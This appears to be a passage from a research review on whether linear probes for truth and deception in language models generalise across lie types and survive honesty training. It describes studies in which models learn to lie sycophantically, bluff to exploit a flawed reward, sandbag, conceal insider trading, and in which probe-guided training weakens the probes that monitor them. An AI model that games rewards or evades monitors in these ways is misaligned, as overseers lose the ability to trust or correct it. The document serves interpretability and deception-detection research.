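The formula is still useful for studying honesty training, because a low plain cosine between a truth direction before and after training could be due only to noise in unused dimensions. But the formula can't replace interventions. In the example, steering along (1, 3) and along (1, −3) pushes the second coordinate in opposite directions. If later layers are sensitive to that coordinate, the two directions will affect behaviour differently, even though they are interchangeable for a probe.

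### Joint training and erasure

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together. It did about as well on each domain, including sycophantic lying, as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that a domain-general direction exists and that probes trained on a single domain fail to find it.

The joint probe shows that one direction can separate true from false, and honest from dishonest, in every domain at once, but the model may not compute anything that corresponds to that direction. Suppose true and false facts separate only along one axis, and sycophantic lies separate from honest answers only along another, at right angles to the first. A probe trained on either domain would then perform at chance on the other. The diagonal between the axes would still separate both perfectly, even though nothing in the model connects them. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest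 that the general directions may be superpositions of specific ones.

A stricter test is to evaluate probes on a domain left out of their training data. Al Zami and colleagues did this with six datasets of honest and dishonest replies from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others, and probes trained on five had an average of 0.850 on the sixth. If each kind of lie had its own unrelated axis, training on more kinds would not help a probe detect a new one. The improvement suggests that at least some of these datasets have something in common, though it could be a feature of the prompts rather than deception.

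Ying and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection to separate general directions from domain-specific ones. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated. The first five directions, all at right angles to one another, were accurate across the domains. The first direction's scores ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test about insider trading. After removing these directions and others shared by smaller groups of domains, they still found directions that worked on one domain and performed near chance on most others.

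In a second experiment, they erased everything a linear probe could use to recognise one type of truth, then refitted the probes for the other types. The refitted probes still classified their own domains perfectly, but transfer between domains was unaffected for some pairs and fell to chance for others. The researchers then fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, and most of its capacity went to subspaces shared by three to six domains. They call this a spectrum, with general, partly shared and domain-specific directions in the same language model.

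A model with a spectrum of truth directions, from general to domain-specific, can still have a shared mechanism, but ablation is less likely to find it. If five separate directions each carry truth across domains, removing one may leave a training gain intact because the model can use the other four. The gain's survival would then be only weak evidence that training instilled task-specific habits alone. Separate changes could also be mistaken for a shared one, because training on several tasks could adjust several domain-specific directions separately while a joint probe might still register one general change.

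*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), by Yoo and Skapars, also distinguishes the information in the activations from what a probe detects. Probes trained on other data scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three deception tests, two about insider trading and one about deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on the tests themselves, using only 100 dimensions of the activations, scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations therefore contained the information in all three tests, but the directions learned from other data missed some of it.

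### Directions that can be read but not used

If the general direction were part of a mechanism that produces truthful answers, pushing a model along it should change those answers. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

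with and without steering at layer 15. They compared 14 domain-specific directions with a general one.

The domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which means the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one rose by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, so the odds fell by about 7%. Neither kind of steering reliably turned wrong answers into right ones. The effective directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one.

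This is weak evidence against the idea that one general direction controls truthfulness, because the questions tested factual knowledge and gave the model no reason to lie. Ying and colleagues note that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which put it at a disadvantage on a purely factual test. A test of honesty would involve steering a model that knows the answer but is under pressure to deny it. Other papers, including *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), have also found that success at detecting deception does not always coincide with success at controlling it.

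Broad directions can affect dishonest behaviour in some settings. Al Zami and colleagues built one by asking Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to play deceptive characters (a spin doctor, a cover-up operator) and honest ones (an ombudsman, a fact checker), then subtracting the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. They added this direction while the model answered 27 prompts that gave it an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. The average disclosure score fell from 0.48 to 0.20, where 1 means the model revealed the fact. Adding either of two random directions had no such effect.

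However, the steered answers also took on the deceptive characters' manner. The direction may change which character the model plays without changing any representation of truth. Honesty training could raise scores on many tasks in the same way, by making the model act like a more candid character. That would be a kind of shared mechanism, but a different one from a stronger link between what the model represents as true and what it says.

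### Post-training and sycophancy

Training can change how much a model's representations of different types of truth overlap. Ying and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained chat versions. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on factual, definitional, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. The probe directions for sycophancy and for the other truth types were also less similar in the chat models. Post-training thus seems to make the representation of sycophantic lying more distinct from that of factual truth, though the factual truth direction itself may be fairly stable.

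Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift could help to explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison can't establish that, because post-training also changes many other things. The pattern was also less robust in two Qwen models, where it appeared only when the researchers fitted the probes with much stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Even 0.74 is modest, so the base models had not represented sycophancy as just another falsehood.

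The comparison suggests a measurement for honesty training. Suppose a developer trains a chat model not to flatter users, and it becomes less sycophantic. If the training worked by reconnecting sycophancy with the representation of factual truth, transfer between the two should rise from about 0.6 toward the base model's 0.74 or higher. If transfer stays near 0.6, the model may have improved through stronger coupling or learned a habit specific to users' opinions.

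### Different probes for different deceptions

A model might have a common representation of its own intention to deceive even if its representations of truth vary. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation in Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model the same factual statement after an honest system prompt and after a dishonest one, then trained a probe to identify which prompt preceded the statement. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would learn from the intention the prompt created rather than from whether the statement was true.

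They trained 2,000 such probes with different prompts, facts, layers and choices of token. The wording of the system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. Across ten deception datasets, the standard prompts gave a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe, chosen on separate data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. On MASK questions about known facts, a probe built around dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697, compared with 0.374 for the standard one.

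Part of that last gain comes from choosing the best probe after seeing the results. To see how much was luck, the researchers picked the best probe on half of each dataset and checked it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, so different probes suit different kinds of deception. The researchers also wrote a new test for each of the 16 types. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 tests but ranked in the top three on only eight.

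The 16 probes fell into four groups with similar outputs. The six probes in the most tightly correlated group, which included those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of about 0.85. Many probes also did well on several of the new tests, which Natarajan and colleagues take as a sign of a partly shared signal of deceptive intent. Honesty training might therefore act on a few directions, each shared by several kinds of deception. Evidence that it changed one of these directions would support a claim about the kinds of deception that share it, but not about the other kinds.

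### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test lie detectors on a wider range of lies. According to Al Zami and colleagues, it contains 72,863 honest and dishonest responses in seven datasets, generated by four open-weight models. As in MASK, a lie is a response that contradicts the model's own belief. Two of the datasets use models fine-tuned to lie, which raise separate problems.

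The benchmark's Mean Probe learns from honest and dishonest instructions and reads layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe by the same recipe at layer 40, the middle of the network. These are the AUROCs on the other five datasets:

| Dataset | The lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model makes a false claim about itself, such as being human | 1.00 | 0.97 |
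| Instructed deception | The model lies about a fact because the prompt encourages it | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | The model conceals its use of an insider tip | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm-pressure choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing a hazardous answer that it knows | 0.12 | 0.94 |

The score of 0.12 means the probe ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies in 88% of pairs. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found the same reversal in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B with probes trained on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. Most of their probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on denials of hazardous knowledge. A probe with separate dimensions for truth and polarity, following Bürger and colleagues, did no better (0.14 and 0.15 at the two layers they tried), so the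 known problem with negation does not explain the reversal.

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to direct fabrications. If so, adjusting the model along a shared direction would make it more honest on one kind of lie and less honest on the other, which would be strong evidence against a single mechanism. The layer-40 results make that conclusion doubtful, at least for Llama, because the same method applied 20 layers later ranks the same lies almost perfectly and fails on insider trading instead. In Mistral, though, the reversal persisted at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

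Differences in wording make both the failure and the success harder to interpret. In Llama's data, 125 of the 139 lies about hazardous knowledge are denials such as "I do not know the answer", compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial as a lie, without using any activations, has an AUROC of 0.916, barely below the layer-40 probe's 0.94.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore isolated 190 replies that all read "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The layer-40 probe scored 0.779, a little above the 0.733 that the best few per cent of random directions reached. The direction built from deceptive and honest characters scored 0.721, below that level, although it had averaged 0.899 across the five full datasets. It also didn't do well on those datasets in every model, averaging 0.900 in Gemma, 0.762 in Mistral and only 0.441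 in Qwen.

A detector can do well on several kinds of lie by tracking how the model phrases its replies. This matters because honesty training changes phrasing. If a model learns to replace "I don't know" with "I can't help with that", a probe sensitive to denials will register a large change on every task where the model used to deny knowledge, whether or not a representation of deception changed.

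### Training on half the lie types

Hopkins and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a general concept of lying from examples. They collected about 200,000 labelled replies in 12 settings, including sycophancy, invented reasoning and sandbagging (pretending to be less capable). They then used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-3 models to answer whether the assistant in a transcript had lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the rest.

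The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but levelled off at 0.70–0.75 on held-out types, hardly above what the models achieved with a prompt and no fine-tuning. Adding more types of lie to the training data didn't help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Detectors transferred better to lies that superficially resembled those they were trained on. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to work with ASCII text worked on deliberately bad chess moves, but detectors trained on factual lies failed on role-play.

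These detectors were fine-tuned models, not probes, so the result concerns what fine-tuning teaches and not everything the activations contain. This makes it more relevant to honesty training, because teaching a model to report whether it lied is close to teaching it to confess. Even with varied data, what the detectors learned mostly did not transfer to other kinds of lie. Honesty training can still produce broad gains, as *Spilling the Beans* reported, but training on several kinds of lie doesn't produce a shared mechanism by default.

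The held-out failures may also make the lies look more separate than they are, because some responses labelled as lies, besides the role-play cases, may not be lies. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model may be unable to tell what caused its own answer. In one setting, a star beside a multiple-choice option led the model to choose it, and the model then gave a plausible explanation that didn't mention the star. If the process that generates the explanation has no access to the star's influence, the model is not concealing anything, and a detector that looks for a common sign of lying would be correct not to flag the explanation.

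### More varied data and a direct question

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for a common representation. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources. About half the transcripts contained lies, nearly all of which anyone could identify from the conversation or from common knowledge. They then tested the probes on lies that depend on what the particular model believes. On politically sensitive questions that models developed in China sometimes answer falsely, all four types of probe, including a linear one, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

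In another test, the researchers asked each multiple-choice question ten times and kept it only if the model always gave the same answer. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. In every Qwen3.5 model with at least 9 billion parameters, their most flexible probe detected almost perfectly whether the model's reply still matched its belief. That probe, a small neural network that reads many layers and tokens at once, did better here than the linear probes. Its success therefore shows that information about honesty is available across different lies, but not that this information is encoded along one direction.

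The difference from the other studies may come from the amount and variety of training data, the use of larger models, or where the activations were probed. Hollinsworth and colleagues often added a question after the reply, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared the activations for "Yes" and "No". Answering such a question requires the model to reduce many kinds of dishonesty to one judgement. In the larger Qwen3.5 models, the models' probabilities for the two answers detected the hint-induced changes about as well as the best probe did.

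A common representation could therefore appear when the model evaluates a reply but play no part in producing it. Honesty training that strengthened only this evaluation would make the model better at admitting lies on many tasks without making it less likely to tell them. To find out whether the representation also affects the reply, researchers would have to intervene on the activations before the model gives its first answer and check whether that answer changes.

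## Probe readings before and after training

A model may have a representation of truth that honesty training leaves untouched. Researchers can check this by probing the representation before and after training. For the second reading, they can reuse the old probe or fit a new one, but these methods test different things.

### Frozen and refit probes

A frozen probe shows whether the old readout still works after training. A refit probe shows whether the information is still linearly available, meaning that some direction in the trained model's activations separates true statements from false ones.

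1. Run the original model on labelled statements, record its activations at one layer and token, and fit w and b on some of the statements. Keep the rest for testing.
2. Choose the layer by how well the probe does on the original model. Choosing it by the trained model's results would bias the comparison.
3. Run the trained model on the test statements and compute w·x + b with the old w and b. This is the frozen reading.
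4. Record the trained model's activations on the fitting statements, fit a new w and b, and score the test statements with those. This is the refit reading.

If the researcher rescales the activations before fitting the probe, they have to reuse the original model's means and variances when applying the frozen probe to the trained model. Recomputing them on the trained model could cancel the kind of shift the frozen probe is meant to detect.

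The probe also has to work well on the original model, or its failure on the trained model means nothing. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), the researchers fit truth probes on 1,600 statements from four datasets, keep only the layers where the training AUROC is at least 0.95, and confirm that the probes generalise before applying them to fine-tuned models.

In a made-up example with two-dimensional activations, the original model represents true statements at (2, 0) and false ones at (−2, 0), so the probe's score is the first coordinate, with a threshold at zero.

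| Effect of training | True statements | False statements | Frozen accuracy | Frozen AUROC | Refit AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Shift | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Nonlinear code | (2, 2) and (−2, −2) | (2, −2) and (−2, 2) | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If both probes work, the old direction still separates true statements from false ones. A change in honesty then probably comes from how later computation uses the representation, or from something the probes don't measure. A shift is a borderline case, because the frozen probe still ranks the statements perfectly but its threshold is in the wrong place.

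If the frozen probe fails and the refit probe works, the information has moved to another direction. That alone is weak evidence about honesty, since training for other purposes can also rotate a representation. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* cautions that a refit probe can also succeed by detecting a trace that fine-tuning left in the activations.

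If both fail, no linear probe works at that layer and token, but the information may still be in the model. In the nonlinear code above, the product of the two coordinates is 4 for every true statement and −4 for every false one, so a nonlinear probe that uses this product would make no mistakes.

The remaining combination is a frozen probe that works and a refit probe that fails. This shouldn't occur, because refitting could have produced the old direction again. If it does, something went wrong in the fitting. For example, there may have been too few statements for the number of dimensions.

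*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) extends this scheme to five levels: reusing the old linear probe, refitting it, trying a nonlinear probe at the same layer, probing another layer, and having a different model judge the input or output. The first two levels alone can miss information that is still present. In one experiment, a vision model learned to classify birds while a method called LEACE removed linear information about the background at layer 9. At that layer, the old probe's AUROC for the background was 0.44 and a refit linear probe's was 0.59, but a nonlinear probe's was above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers.

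### Models that stop admitting ignorance

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it invent answers to questions it used to decline. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model can no longer recognize the questions it can't answer, or still recognizes them but answers anyway. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, its honesty fell substantially on FalseQA, where some questions have no answer because they rest on a false premise.

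They then fitted logistic regression probes to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Although the fine-tuned model had become much less honest, probes fitted on the original model kept a high AUROC on it, and probes refitted on it did well at every layer. The same held when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA.

The researchers also found behavioural evidence: when they trained the damaged model on examples of saying "I don't know", its honesty rebounded after only 60 gradient updates. They take this speed as a sign that the model still represented which questions it could answer and only had to relearn how to express that.

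However, a model can also learn in a few updates to refuse more questions of every kind. In the full comparison on five benchmarks, this retraining raised the average F1 score for spotting unanswerable questions from 52.0 to 70.6. (F1 combines the share of refusals that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused.) But the gap between the refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions grew only from 31.1 to 33.4 points, and on FalseQA it shrank from 23.3 to 20.9 points. If half the FalseQA questions are answerable, those figures imply that the model's refusal rate on them rose from about 26% to about 65%. Much of the recovery therefore probably came from refusing more questions of every kind, so its speed is weak evidence that the model was drawing on preserved knowledge.

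A second repair gives better evidence. Shi and colleagues looked for neurons that mattered for honesty, mattered less for HotpotQA, and had changed a lot during fine-tuning. They restored these neurons' original weights and added a small correction so they would work with the rest of the fine-tuned network. The average F1 rose to 72.8 and the refusal gap to 42.6 points, while accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed (30.65% before, 30.30% after). The repair changed about 20% of the parameters and used 256 examples.

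Restoring the chosen neurons without the correction gave an F1 of 66.0, compared with 54.2 for the same number of random neurons. With the correction, even random neurons reached 65.4, so the ability to express ignorance is not confined to a small, sharply defined set of neurons.

It is less clear what the probes detected. They separated questions the researchers had labelled answerable from those they had labelled unanswerable, but a question with a false premise may look odd. A probe could detect that oddness without detecting anything about the limits of the model's knowledge. In a related objection, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is truthful.

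### A probe that still works on a bluffing model

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses puzzles where the truth is exact and the reward for dishonesty is explicit. Each puzzle has facts, rules for deriving new facts, and a goal. The model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, has to label the goal "derivable" or "underivable". It supports "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a list of everything that follows from the facts.

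The reward in the reinforcement learning stage had a deliberate flaw, in that it paid an amount b for "derivable" even without a valid proof. When the goal isn't derivable, that answer is a bluff that always earns b. The honest answer earns r if the list is valid, which happens with probability p. Bluffing therefore pays better on average whenever

p·r < b.

For example, with p = 0.77 and b = 0.6, r has to be above 0.78 for honesty to earn more reward than dishonesty. In some runs, a program checked the list. In others, a lottery awarded r at random with the same average, so the model gained nothing by writing better lists.

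The model rarely bluffed before this training. When the researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 underivable puzzles, it bluffed at least once on only 61 of them. After ten of the runs on puzzles with two-step proofs, the model gave the honest answer on at most 1% of underivable puzzles.

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted their probe before the reinforcement learning, using activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes its answer. They split 800 puzzles 70/30 between fitting and testing and chose layer 27, where the probe was 99% accurate. The table gives some of their results. The payoff ratio is pr/b, with p measured before training, so bluffing initially earns more reward when the ratio is below 1.

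| Run | Payoff ratio | Honest answers | Refit accuracy | Frozen accuracy | Frozen AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step proofs, checked | 0.40 | 0% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 0.916 |
| Two-step proofs, lottery | 0.95 | 1% | 97.9% | 72.5% | 0.987 |
| Two-step proofs, checked | 0.95 | 85% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 0.999 |
| Two-step proofs, checked | 3.00 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 1.000 |
| Three-step proofs, checked | 0.50 | 0% | 89.2% | 50.8% | 0.895 |
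| Three-step proofs, checked | 2.00 | 93% | 89.2% | 92.1% | 0.972 |

Across the ten collapsed runs, the frozen probe's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99, and the refit probe's accuracy was between 97.5% and 98.8%. The models had almost entirely stopped giving truthful answers about underivable puzzles, but their activations still separated those puzzles from derivable ones.

The frozen probe's accuracy, in contrast, fell along with honesty. In the runs that stayed honest or became honest again, underivable puzzles scored between −18 and −9 on average. In the collapsed runs they averaged between +2 and +13, above the threshold but well below the derivable puzzles (+22 to +27). With its original threshold, the frozen probe classified 55–98% of underivable puzzles in these runs as derivable, much as the model now did.

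The collapse changed the activations that the probe reads, which a pure change in coupling would not have done. This is probably because the probe measures a mixture. In a model that answers honestly, "this goal is derivable" and "I am about to answer 'derivable'" almost always go together, so a probe fitted on such a model can use either. Once the model bluffs on everything, the part that tracks the answer would move up for every underivable puzzle, while the part that tracks the truth would keep derivable and underivable puzzles apart. This explanation fits the results at layer 25, two layers earlier and so a little further from the answer, where the frozen AUROC in the collapsed runs was 0.99 or higher.

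Four runs are more relevant to honesty training because the model's honesty recovered. At a payoff ratio of 0.95 with the checker, its honesty rate first fell to between 6% and 48%. Meanwhile, its lists were becoming valid more often, which raised the average reward for honesty, and by step 160 its honesty rate was back up to 68–85%. The frozen probe's AUROC was at least 0.994 at the end of these runs.

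### Drift without honesty training

Knowing how much a frozen probe's performance drops after other kinds of training helps in interpreting a drop after honesty training. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tracked a probe through training unrelated to honesty. Each prompt listed names paired with one-word tasks, added filler, and then asked for one name's task. The probe read the correct task from the activation at the last token.

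During reinforcement learning on a coding reward, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against attributing that half to rotation and the rest to lost information, because a refitted probe can lose accuracy when the new representation is harder to learn from a limited number of examples. In a separate measurement during training on code, with ten pairs in each prompt, the model's own recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510, and the refitted probe showed no clear trend.

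A frozen probe's score can drop by 0.15 without any change in honesty. A study of honesty training therefore needs a comparison model, trained for just as long on data unrelated to honesty, to show how far the score drifts without honesty training.

Probe accuracy can also rise with performance. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-2-7B's mistakes on this task fell from 194 to 58 out of 400, and probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. Honesty training would produce roughly this pattern if it improved the representation itself, although the task here was plain recall.

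*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slower drift in representations. If honesty training follows the same pattern, a frozen probe might work well just after the behaviour changes but poorly after much more training.

The same paper uses a probe design that would suit honesty research. The researchers fine-tune the model on sequences built with only some of the rules it knows. They fit a linear probe on sequences that follow the rules used in fine-tuning and test it on sequences that follow the rules left out. The probe succeeds only if the model still represents both sets of rules in the same way. In a study of honesty, the equivalent would be to fit a probe on facts the trained model states honestly and test it on facts it lies about.

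Fel and colleagues found that probes fitted before training often still work afterwards, even when internal representations guide the training. In one experiment they trained OLMo-3-7B on preference data that normally makes it more sycophantic, and penalised its reliance on a sycophancy direction. Its sycophancy stayed near the starting level. The original direction's AUROC for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refit probe detected it perfectly throughout.

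In another experiment, Qwen3.5-9B learned number puzzles in an environment with a forbidden file that contained the target. Lowering the reward when a probe detected the model reading the file nearly eliminated this behavior. The original probe's accuracy (averaged over the two classes) fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90, while probes refit after training scored 0.97–0.98. The original probe became unreliable, with an accuracy of 0.57, only when training could directly change the activations it read.

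The old probe can keep working even when the direction rotates a long way. When Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to be less harmful, the difference of means between harmful and safe answers rotated by about 50 degrees, but the old probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. If two groups start 4 units apart along the old direction, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, then after a 50-degree rotation the groups are still 4 × cos 50° ≈ 2.6 units apart along it. That is about five standard deviations, so the old probe would still rank nearly every pair correctly. A low cosine between the old and new directions therefore does not by itself show that a model has stopped representing something in the old way.

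### Does this point to coupling?

These results make a reasonable case that honesty depends heavily on the coupling between a model's answers and its internal representation of truth. Bottman and Oblomkov's model went from rarely bluffing to almost always bluffing, yet the frozen probe ranked puzzles almost as well as before. Shi and colleagues' model stopped admitting ignorance, but old and new probes both kept working. In Laubrock's experiments with negated statements, by contrast, post-training corrected the models' answers, even though probes had already separated true from false perfectly. Honesty training could therefore plausibly make a model more honest without improving its representation of truth.

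The weakest step in this argument is the inference from how models lose honesty to how they gain it. A model that bluffs after reinforcement learning was honest beforehand, so the pathway from its representation of truth to its answer already existed. Changing the reward or resetting neurons may only restore that pathway. A model that has always flattered users may have no such pathway, so honesty training might have to build one or change the representation. Laubrock's base models are closer to this case because their answers were poor from the start, but they were making mistakes, not lying. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) provides some evidence of honesty gained from a model's usual starting point. Fine-tuning guided by a probe raised the MASK score of Qwen3-14B, though using a probe as the training signal makes its later readings harder to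 interpret.

A collapse in honest answers may also not be a loss of coupling in the relevant sense. Take the earlier toy model, with t at +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, but replace the pressure term with a constant k. The model now answers "true" whenever

s = c·t + k

is above zero. With c = 1 and k = 0 it is always right. If training raises k to 3, s is 4 for true statements and 2 for false ones, and the model calls everything true. But c, the weight on the truth, hasn't changed, and s still ranks every true statement above every false one. The model has simply acquired a strong preference for one answer. The collapsed models in *Honesty Is a Race*, which answered "derivable" almost every time, may have been like this.

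Laubrock uses signal detection theory to distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a judge's evidence separates two classes, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the judge needs before choosing one answer over the other. Raising k changes only the criterion. But when Laubrock's models judged whether a human or an AI had written a text, their answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order, even though probes separated the two kinds well. Changing the criterion couldn't cause this, because it affects every text equally and so leaves their order unchanged.

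Researchers can in principle tell the two cases apart by comparing the AUROC of the model's own log-odds for its two possible answers with the probe's AUROC. If both are high and the model still gives the same answer every time, training has changed the criterion. If the probe's AUROC is high and the log-odds' is low, the information the probe detects isn't affecting the answer.

Ravulapalli and Chadha ran a related test on Pythia-1.4B near the end of pretraining. On 193 questions that the model got wrong, they compared a decoder trained on the model's final internal state with one trained on its output scores for the candidate answers. They found no detectable difference in performance (the difference in log loss was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162). Both decoders were weak, with accuracies of 14% and 18% among 25 candidates, so the test could have missed a real difference.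 Still, when a probe recovers a correct answer that the model didn't give, that answer may be just as recoverable from the model's output scores.

Information that a probe can read may also have no effect on the model's answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha steered Pythia-1.4B toward the answer their probe decoded whenever it differed from the model's own. At the end of pretraining, this raised accuracy from 0.323 to 0.753, but at an early checkpoint it lowered accuracy slightly, from 0.255 to 0.238. Steering along the probe's direction could therefore change the output by the end of pretraining, but this doesn't show that the model uses that direction without steering.

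The models are also small. The probing experiments on lost honesty used models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Bottman and Oblomkov's probe readings all come from one model and one kind of synthetic puzzle. Larger models might represent truth more robustly, which would favour coupling, but they might also represent their own deception in ways that honesty training could change.

Even if coupling between representation and answer explains these results, it may not be shared across behaviors. One study tracked answers about derivability and another tracked admissions of ignorance. Neither tested whether the same coupling also controls other behaviors, such as flattery or inventing statistics.

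## Other causes of a changed probe reading

A probe's readings can differ between two versions of a model even if honesty training did not change the model's representation of truth. The probe may measure something that only coincided with truth in the probe's training data. Any fine-tuning can leave a trace that a probe detects, and a different prompt can change the reading without any training. Or the model may never have held the belief that researchers assumed it was hiding.

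### When truth and the expected answer coincide

The probe in *Honesty Is a Race* seemed to measure a mixture of the truth and the answer the model was about to give. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, designed a game that separates the two. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. In the main version, the model replies with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

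| Trial | True bit (t) | Prescribed answer (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The ally trials alone can't establish whether a truth probe fitted on them measures t or a. The model answers truthfully on these trials, so t and a are always equal, and fitting a probe to either one gives the same probe.

On rival trials, a = 1 − t. Write s₁ for the probe's score on a random rival trial with t = 1, and s₀ for its score on one with t = 0. As a truth detector, the probe has

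AUROC for t = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀).

The positive examples of a are the trials with t = 0, so

AUROC for a = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀).

Either s₁ is larger, s₀ is larger, or they tie, so the two AUROCs add up to one. This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model or layer. An AUROC of 0.01 for truth therefore means an AUROC of 0.99 for the prescribed answer, and flipping the sign of the score would rank the rival trials by truth almost perfectly.

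Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game with reinforcement learning until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the ally-fitted probe had a truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. A researcher with only the ally-fitted probe might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth.

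The mixed-fitted probe can't have succeeded by combining the prescribed answer with the user's role. Let r be 0 for an ally and 1 for a rival, and suppose the probe's score were wa + vr + b. It would have to be above zero for both kinds of trial with t = 1:

w + b > 0 (ally) and v + b > 0 (rival), so w + v + 2b > 0.

It would have to be below zero for both kinds with t = 0:

b < 0 (ally) and w + v + b < 0 (rival), so w + v + 2b < 0.

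No weights satisfy both, so the probe must have read something else that carries the true bit.

The comparison shows that the true bit was linearly readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Mixed fitting also used about twice as many examples (700 against roughly 350), including labelled rival trials, and Jayabahu didn't run a version with equal amounts of data. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may have read a copy of the bit retained from the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which counts against simple copying, but no model reliably deceived rivals in that version.

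Ally-fitted probes don't always follow the prescribed answer either. Two models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-fitted probes still had truth AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Even in the models where the probe ended up reversed, it often tracked the truth perfectly at earlier layers. Probing several layers is an easy precaution, although it doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

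The same ambiguity could make honesty training look as if it had repaired a representation of truth. Suppose a model flatters its users, and researchers fit a truth probe on neutral questions, all of which the model answers truthfully. If the probe tracks the model's answer rather than the truth, its truth AUROC under pressure will be close to 0. If training then makes the model answer truthfully under pressure, the same frozen probe will score close to 1, even if the model represented the truth perfectly all along. To avoid this, the fitting data should include facts the model lies about, labelled by what is true. Researchers studying honesty training usually have the known lies this requires.

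Properties other than the expected answer can also coincide with truth. Von Klinski and colleagues made three datasets in which truth conflicts with some other property.

- Obeying instructions: the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]". The true answer breaks the formatting instruction and the false one follows it.
- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt show that false answers earn points, which makes a false answer the more likely continuation.
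- A character's belief: the system prompt gives the model a character who privately believes something false but may or may not say so.

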